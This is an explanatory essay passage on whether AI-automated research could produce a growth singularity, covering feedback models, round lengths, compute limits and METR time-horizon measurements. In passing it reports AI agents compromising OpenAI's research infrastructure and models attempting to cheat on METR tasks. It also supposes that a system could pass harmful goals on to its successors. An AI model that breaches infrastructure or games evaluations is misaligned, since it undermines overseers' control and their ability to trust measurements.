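Better data would not fully solve the problem, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and researchers can measure f(A) only over the range that AI has already covered. Returns above 1 today could fall below 1 later, or the reverse. Rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming either. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but finite on every date.

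### Several technologies at once

AI can improve chips as well as software, and each kind of progress provides more AI labour for the other. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek take up feedback loops between technologies in a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The basic effect is visible with only two technologies. Let A be software efficiency and H the speed of a chip, and keep the number of chips fixed. AI labour is then proportional to A·H. If each technology follows Jones's equation and gets a fixed share of the labour, there is a singularity when

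λ/β for software + λ/β for chips > 1

A software ratio of 0.7 and a chip ratio of 0.5 are each too low to produce a singularity alone, but they add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. A software estimate below 1 therefore does not rule out a singularity for AI as a whole.

Forethought estimates that each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That figure counts all research inputs, including equipment, so the ratio must be lower if only the thinking increases. Forethought puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 75% if AI automates research on both software and chips, and at about 90% if robots also build the factories. The feedback loops that are more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because factories take years to build.

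### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that these growth assumptions need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. His main example is a model by Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that defenders of such growth have to show that it is likely to continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, not just that it is possible.

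Thorstad's evidence comes from fields where research has become less productive. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and money.

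Falling productivity alone does not rule out a singularity, because β already accounts for it. The semiconductor figures imply high returns. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of input, as in Forethought's estimate. If AI could supply all the research effort, the loop would be far above the threshold.

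Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. Jones's equation keeps β the same at every level of technology, so problems get harder at a steady rate but never become impossible, whereas real technologies can run out of improvements. Ord makes the same criticism, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before any singularity, but say the timing is unknown because AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

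### Does research need more computers?

The standard equation assumes that computing capacity is used only to run AI researchers. Researchers also need computers for experiments, so a larger staff sharing the same machines may just wait longer for results.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

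labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With computing fixed, 0.55 replaces λ. If β is 0.5, r is 1.05, and the singularity moves from year 10 in the earlier example to year 20. In this formula, doubling labour always speeds up research by the same factor, however scarce computing is. If instead every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing and nothing can replace experiments, extra labour eventually stops helping. In that case r falls to 1 − β, or 0.5, and A grows only 36-fold in ten years. The computing limit removes the singularity even though the model still treats time as continuous.

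Past data do not settle which version is right, because computing and software have improved together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain past progress with a model in which spending on computing drives progress in algorithms. Their assumptions rule out a singularity from software alone, so the model's good fit is not evidence against one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the computing needed for experiments could hold research back, but find possible workarounds, such as more efficient software that could reduce the computing each experiment needs.

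Recent evidence from Anthropic is also open to both readings. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, shows that pretraining loss has fallen over time, which means the company's models have become better at compressing text. Either larger training runs or better algorithms could have caused this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, not just more computing, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. He called computing an important foundation for AI research, but thought that progress could speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger.

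McCandlish's statements count against the idea that capability depends mainly on the size of training runs. They do not show that research on algorithms can proceed without more computing, because Anthropic has not tried that. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

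METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company has good reason to buy more computers for its researchers when they become more productive, and those computers account for part of the acceleration. Outsiders can hardly check either figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

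A singularity also comes sooner if computing capacity, C, grows. In the r = 1.1 example, C is fixed and the singularity comes in year 10. If C instead grew fourfold every year and all of it ran AI researchers, the singularity would come in year 2.7. With r below 1, exponential growth in C speeds up progress but cannot create a singularity. Assuming fixed C is therefore cautious when dating a software explosion, but only if experiments are not the bottleneck.

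### How much of the curve to believe

Modellers do not expect A to become infinite, so they use the hyperbola only to describe growth before limits take effect. That period could be short and still include an enormous improvement. Ord represents a limit by subtracting from f(A) a term that is negligible at first but eventually stops growth, much as crowding does in a population.

Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reaches physical limits. In the r = 1.1 example, efficiency passes a trillion times its starting level in year 9.4, about seven and a half months before the singularity. By then the doubling time has fallen from eight months to about two weeks, so progress is only 16 times as fast as at the start. On this estimate, software reaches its physical limits while the speed of progress is still far from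 infinite, so a later singularity in the curve would not affect how software actually improves.

The forecasts are also finite. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which summarises Davidson's work with Houlden, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought estimates that the effective computing power used in training has recently doubled every three months. Ten years at that pace is 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold increase, which would use up all of Forethought's estimated room for better software.

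### What happens immediately in these models

Each smooth model leaves out a different delay. In Solomonoff's equations, spending money immediately adds working AI researchers, and their research immediately makes computers cheaper. In Moravec's equations, new knowledge leads to faster computers with no time spent designing or manufacturing them. In the equation built on Jones's work, every software improvement immediately makes all AI researchers more productive. Kurzweil's equation also has immediate feedback, so it lacks a singularity only because its returns are weaker.

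Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, model improvement as separate rounds, then take the continuous limit, as Bellina and colleagues did for milestones. They prove that if capability I grows at least as fast as a·I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite by a date they can calculate. The proof applies to the continuous limit and would fail for rounds of fixed length.

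Jones wrote his equation for whole economies, where growth takes decades and a delay of a few months between an idea and its use hardly matters. With AI, the same delay can become longer than the doubling time. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. In the r = 1.1 example, the doubling time falls below three months after a little more than six years, when software is about 19,000 times as efficient as at the start. From then on, the smooth equation is reliable only if improvements can reach working AI systems without a full round of training.

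## How short can one round of AI research become?

Any fixed minimum on the length of a research round rules out a singularity, but the effect on the forecast depends on how long that minimum is. If rounds can shrink to a few seconds, growth will hardly differ in practice from growth with a singularity, whereas a minimum of three months would change the forecast substantially.

### A minimum of three months

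Suppose each round multiplies AI capability by 1.5, and more capable AI works proportionally faster, so the length of a round is 12 months divided by capability. The first round takes 12 months, the second 8, the third 5.3 and so on. Together they take

12/(1 − 1/1.5) = 36 months

and capability becomes infinite at month 36. If every small gain fed back immediately, capability would follow the r = 2 hyperbola and become infinite sooner, at month 12/ln(1.5), or about 30.

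Now suppose no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds stay the same, since the shortest of them takes 3.6 months. The fifth takes three months instead of 2.4, and every later round also takes three.

| Month | Continuous | Steps, no minimum | Steps, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 28 | 18.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 35 | no value | 25.6 | 11.4 |
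| 36 | no value | infinite | 11.4 |
| 48 | no value | no value | 57.7 |
| 60 | no value | no value | 292 |

From month 29 onwards there are four rounds a year, so capability grows by a factor of 1.5^4, or about five, every year. If the minimum round length were one month, capability would grow about 130-fold a year. With a one-week minimum it would grow more than a billionfold, if a week's work could still produce a 50% gain.

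Better AI plausibly speeds up only part of a round, so real rounds are unlikely to shrink freely and then suddenly stop shrinking. Suppose nine of the first twelve months are research, which speeds up in proportion to capability, and the other three are a training run of fixed length. The rounds then take 12, 9, 7 and 5.7 months, and capability at month 36 is 5 times its starting level instead of 11. The training run slows progress from the second round, long before rounds get close to three months.

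The gain per round may also change as AI improves. The next table keeps the three-month minimum and varies the gain.

| Gain per round | Month 36 | Month 48 | Singularity if there were no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 0.5 each time | 3.5 | 5.5 | none |
| × 1.5 each time | 11.4 | 57.7 | month 36 |
| × 1.5, then × 1.6, × 1.7 and so on | 27.9 | 712 | month 31 |
| 50% at first, then rising in proportion to capability | 53,000 | about 10^71 | month 27 |

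With a minimum round length, none of these cases has a singularity. Growth eventually becomes linear in the first row and exponential in the second. In the last two rows the growth rate keeps rising, and in the last row the number of digits eventually doubles every three months. A minimum round length therefore keeps growth manageable only if the gains per round also stay moderate.

### From seconds to decades

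AI research contains many feedback loops. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts their lengths between seconds and decades, and Forethought estimates several of the delays.

| Loop | Length of a round now | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | from seconds | running the agent and testing the change |
| Fine-tuning | from days | training on new examples and testing the result |
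| Reinforcement learning | probably under three months | waiting for the model to attempt tasks |
| Pre-training | about three months | a long sequence of adjustments to the model |
| Chip design | many months | adapting factories and making enough new chips |
| Chip factories | years | construction |
| A new way of printing chips | decades | research and development of new machines |

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a memory. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding and immediately run the new version, so this loop comes closest to the instant feedback of the smooth equations. But Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly, because the model itself stays the same. Better instructions can help a model use the abilities it has but add little beyond that.

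Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a relatively small set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If each attempt takes an hour, and training needs 500 updates that each wait for attempts by the latest version of the model, the run takes about three weeks however many chips the company has. Faster models shorten the attempts, but companies also want to train on longer tasks, which lengthens them. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suggests that progress may level off where it can't.

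Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips can shorten the run only up to a point.

The slower loops have plenty of room for improvement. Forethought estimates that chips could become about a hundred times better within the current technology and a million times better in total. Factories could then make about 100,000 times as many using energy captured on Earth. If the past relationship between computing and capability holds, better software could add about four jumps as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip technology could add about two more, and increased chip production another two to five.

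A company in a hurry would use the fastest loops first. As those loops ran out of improvements, Forethought expects the company to move on to the next fastest and look for ways to shorten the slow ones. The average round could therefore get longer as AI improves, even if every individual loop gets faster. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows. Further progress would then depend on the loops that involve chips and factories.

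This is a problem for forecasts with a singularity, because they need rounds to keep getting shorter while the gains continue. The loop that takes seconds can keep getting shorter for a while, but its gains probably won't continue. Chip factories could supply large gains for a long time, but nobody knows how to build one in a few hours.

### Does every improvement need a new model?

Some improvements in AI software take effect only in a newly trained model. A better internal design, for example, usually requires starting again from pre-training. If every round of research has to include this step, training time alone might prevent a singularity.

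Better software can make training faster as well as making models more capable. Suppose a model's capability is proportional to the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by the length of the training run and the efficiency of the software. If a company with a fixed stock of chips makes its software 1.5 times as efficient, it can train for as long as before and get a model 1.5 times as capable, or train an equally capable model in two-thirds of the time.

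In the running example, every round delivers both benefits in full, which would require software to become 2.25 times as efficient each round. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold per round, the company could split the gain evenly between the two benefits. Capability would then rise by 22% per round, and each round would be 18% shorter than the last. Starting from 12 months, the rounds would add up to 65 months instead of 36. Retraining would delay the singularity by more than two years but not remove it.

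Ord discusses a version of this idea from Eth and Davidson, in which AI systems keep making their successors faster to train. Eth and Davidson do not suggest that this could go on indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, though nobody has established what it is. The three months in Forethought's estimate is how long companies currently spend training a leading model, which reflects their budgets and ambitions as well as technical constraints. They could train a smaller model much faster. Forethought says the delays might shrink during an intelligence explosion, and a minimum of one month instead of three would raise growth in the example from fivefold to 130-fold a year.

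Companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Suppose scaffolding and fine-tuning double the capability of every new model almost immediately, after which their gains run out. In the example, the first round then takes six months and the second takes four. Three-month rounds begin at month 10 instead of month 29, and capability at month 36 is 115 instead of 11. The explosion comes about a year and a half sooner, but capability still grows fivefold a year afterwards because the slow loop of training new models sets the long-run pace.

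Security work and checks also take up part of each round. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Two weeks is about 4% of a year-long round but about 15% of a three-month one. If research gets faster but checks take as long as they do now, they will fill a growing share of each round, and companies will be under more pressure to shorten the checks.

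Pausing one research loop does not stop the others. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable class of models, Astra, and the reinforcement learning compute assigned to it fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers who were waiting on the slowest part of one project could continue with another.

### Overlapping projects

Many teams work at once in a large company, so some improvement arrives almost every day rather than one every few months. This seems to favour the smooth equations, but feedback can still be slow even when improvements are frequent, just as a university awards degrees every summer although each student takes several years to earn one.

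Suppose three teams each need three months to produce a model 1.5 times as capable as the best one available when they started. If they all start together, the best model improves by 50% every three months. If they start a month apart, a new model comes out every month, and each is 14.5% more capable than the last. Three of these monthly steps multiply capability by 1.5, so capability grows about fivefold a year in both cases.

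With a hundred teams, the steps would be too small to notice, but capability would always be 1.5 times what it was three months earlier, because each model started from what was available then. This is growth with a fixed delay, so the curve is smooth but has no singularity.

This argument holds only if a project gets no help from AI released after it begins, but researchers can switch to a better coding agent mid-project, on the day it becomes available. The agent may fix a bug or spot a failing training run and so improve a model due the following week. Some of the feedback then arrives after days instead of months.

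Such partial help could matter a great deal. Ichida showed that with spread-out delays, a singularity can survive when most feedback is late, provided some of it is almost immediate. Real feedback always takes some time, so a strict singularity remains impossible. But if help in the final days of a project could produce a large part of its gain, the effective length of a round would be much closer to days than to months. Such late help probably can't do this at present, because researchers have already fixed the design and most of the data by the last week of a training run.

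### How much of the loop AI already runs

If AI contributed little to research, the length of a round would depend on people, and none of this would matter much. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

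AI agents already do more hours of work than OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites 5.7 agent workdays per researcher from the company's next report, in November. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. That fits the trend Emberson found in the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Researchers may also have switched to more expensive models, so the amount of useful work may not have risen as fast.

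The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main results:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

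Some of the improvement may have come from changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents during these months, rather than from better models. Success also varies by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This unevenness limits how much shorter a round can get. If AI instantly did the work that now takes nine-tenths of a round's time and left the rest unchanged, the round would be a tenth as long. Only speeding up the remaining work could shorten it further. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing to become a tighter constraint as other delays disappear.

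Choosing what to work on may be one of those tasks. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August, and people still set the research priorities. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that leading agents perform poorly when a research question has no clear goal, though it leaves open whether self-improving AI would need this ability. The weakness may not last. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI researchers were asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

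Some delays within a round seem to be shrinking. OpenAI researchers used to wait for colleagues to help when an experiment failed for technical reasons, but agents now solve many of these problems. Several teams noticed fewer people coming to their help sessions in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but unlike most of the other figures, it directly concerns waiting time.

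Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A model leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings, and it is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates because a model can lead a task and fail at it.

Controlled experiments would give a clearer answer, but they are getting harder to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025, and began a larger trial with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many programmers then refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected to gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse,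 so the trial would underestimate its benefits. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic avoided this problem by looking at how fast the company's models improved on clearly defined tasks. It found a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, but this cannot show whether rounds are getting shorter. Anthropic could have doubled its rate of progress by completing twice as many rounds a year or by making twice as much progress in each, and only shorter rounds would move it towards a singularity.

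Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that would give a fuller picture. They point out that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and rarely test the choice of research ideas. The proposed measures include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide computing between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on computing. The paper also proposes recording which actions AI systems may take without human approval, which would show where people could still hold up a round.

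The length of a round is not among the 14. Ord recommends tracking it and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. With figures for successive models, outsiders could check whether rounds were getting shorter and whether they were nearing a minimum.

### When rounds stop shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could make rounds arbitrarily short. He describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold if each round kept improving AI by the same percentage:

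- Phase 0: people do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates.
- Phase 2: rounds have reached their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
- Phase 3: improvements run out, and capability levels off.

A hyperbola could fit phase 1 well until near the end, when the growth rate would still be rising, but more slowly. A forecaster who had seen only the earlier part could not have predicted this slowdown from the curve alone.

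In the running example, phase 1 lasts 29 months and growth then continues at fivefold a year. How long phase 2 lasts depends on how high capability can rise. If it could reach a trillion times its starting level, Forethought's estimate for software efficiency, phase 2 would take about 16 years. With a tenfold gain in each three-month round, it would take about three years. Forethought also considers a theoretical maximum of 100 times the recent speed of progress, with the effective computing power used in training doubling roughly every day. A trillionfold increase would then take about six weeks.

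The limit could also come much sooner. Ord lists several possible causes, including the capacity of silicon chips, the design of neural networks, and a lack of training data on things people rarely write down. An explosion might even stall because of weaknesses in the AI system that started it.

Ord warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead of five years at the old pace, which might give it lasting dominance. Larger jumps between models would also leave less opportunity to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. A system with harmful goals could also pass them on to every successor it helped to build.

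Chan and colleagues add that governments and other institutions may not speed up along with AI research. In the example, a law that takes two years to draft and pass during phase 2 would apply to systems 26 times as capable as those its drafters had in mind.

One restriction Ord mentions is a compulsory pause whenever AI reaches a certain level of capability, which would directly lengthen the rounds. If a rule made every round in the example last at least six months, growth in phase 2 would fall from fivefold to 2.25-fold a year. But companies could respond by fitting more progress into each round, and a 2.25-fold gain every six months would restore the original pace. Ord also mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month. Companies could not get around these by making more progress per round, but regulators would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

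## Do measurements of AI capability follow a hyperbola?

METR's time horizon, the best-known long-run measure of AI capability, is the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. If capability were growing hyperbolically, the horizon would double in less and less time. Its doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four or less, but a single change in how companies train their models could have caused that fall. The newest models are also so close to the limit of what METR's tests can measure that it is hard to tell whether the doubling time is still falling.

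### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI capability in terms of how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

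As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

p = 1/(1 + (T/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, T is the human time for the task, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at tasks a quarter as long as H and a 20% chance at tasks four times as long.

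The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

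### From two seconds to a working week

The table gives some of the estimates. METR extended its set of tasks in January 2026, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | |
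| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.3 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew 1,500-fold in six years, doubling every seven months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With the extended tasks, the doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

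Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were still too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

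Some of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, task length hardly affects difficulty for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons rose through this range between early 2024 and early 2025. This effect can't explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes the relation between human time and difficulty is close to what METR assumes.

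### The limit of the tests

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond almost all the tasks, and the crossing point depends on a few failures. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the extended set. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated.

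This makes it hard to say how fast the horizon has grown lately. GPT-5 and Mythos Preview came out eight months apart. If the true figure for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, the horizon doubled every 4.2 months in that period, which would mean growth has not accelerated since 2024. If it was 55 hours, the horizon doubled every 1.7 months, which would mean growth has accelerated a great deal.

Later models were even harder to measure. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, though it judged the results consistent with the existing trend. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours by counting attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours by leaving them out, and over 270 hours by counting them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust.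 The gap between the lowest and the highest equals a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 November 2026, is an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time was three to four months a year earlier, so it seems to have stopped shrinking, although the tasks have changed and the new figure is probably an average over a longer period.

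The update raised the ceiling partly by relying on estimated human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in these times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor changes neither how fast they double nor the date of a fitted singularity. An error that grows with the length of the task would change both. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be rising faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

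A second doubt is whether the trend extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The best recent models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models have therefore improved here too, but there are still too few ratings to fit a growth curve.

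Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. The gap is strong evidence that a week-long benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a week of ordinary work. The slower growth is weaker evidence, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and probably choose harder ones as the agents improve.

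### Eight curves, tested on later data

The most careful comparison of growth curves is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, where models have five attempts to submit working machine learning code and no access to outside tools.

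Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is time in years. For METR's data, y is the logarithm of the horizon H, so a straight line in y means that H grows exponentially.

| Curve | Formula | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| one straight line | y = a + bt | none |
| separate lines for reasoning and other models | two lines, each with its own a and b | none |
| line with at most one bend | the data determine whether and where it bends | none |
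| line with a logarithmic boost | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | none |
| quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | none |
| power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | none |
| exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | none |
| hyperbola | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | at t0 |

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

As Roodman had done for economic output, Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the results up to an early date (January 2024 for the time horizon) and measured how far the curve's predictions were from all later results. It then repeated the test, adding one more result to the fit each time. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.

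On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023, and the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on each of these measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Progress on WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

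The two lines had an advantage because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known where to divide the data, so the test shows that the two lines describe the period well, but not that they could have predicted the speed-up.

Epoch AI also had to rule out more frequent model releases as the cause of the acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point every month. With yearly releases, its best public model is six months out of date on average. With monthly releases, the average delay is half a month. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore gives public models a one-time gain of about five and a half points on top of the usual progress, even though research has not sped up. A fit that weights every release equally also gives more weight to years with more releases.

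To deal with this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. First it used only record-setting models, then all the main numbered releases from the three leading companies, then the best score available on each day. Finally, it drew straight lines between successive records, so that a burst of small releases counts no more than one large release covering the same progress. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four.

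### A steeper kind of hyperbola

For METR's data, Epoch AI's hyperbola is much steeper than the hyperbolas in the rest of this subject, because it is the logarithm of the horizon that follows the curve. The horizon itself is then

H = e^a·e^(b/(t0 − t))

The table compares this with an ordinary hyperbola. Both start at one hour with four years left and reach two hours with two years left.

| Years left | Ordinary hyperbola, H | Hyperbola in the logarithm of H |
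|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 0.5 | 8 hours | 128 hours |
| 0.25 | 16 hours | 32,768 hours |
| 0.1 | 40 hours | 550 billion hours |

Epoch AI's last two curves lie on either side of the boundary that Moravec looked for, between growth with a singularity and growth without one. When the logarithm of H grows exponentially, H follows an equation of the form dx/dt = x·(1 + ln x), which has no singularity. When the logarithm follows a hyperbola, the equation becomes dx/dt = x·(1 + ln x)², which has a singularity.

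None of the eight curves is an ordinary hyperbola in H, of the form C/(t* − t)^q. Kwa and colleagues tested one in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better, but their data ended before most of the speed-up. So neither study shows how well an ordinary hyperbola would predict the record since 2024.

### One change that looks like steady acceleration

A hyperbola would in any case be hard to tell from two straight lines on a logarithmic scale. For example, an AI system's horizon might start at one minute and double every eight months for four years, then every four months after a new training method arrives. The table compares this with an ordinary hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 8.

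| Year | One change of pace in year 4 | Hyperbola with q = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
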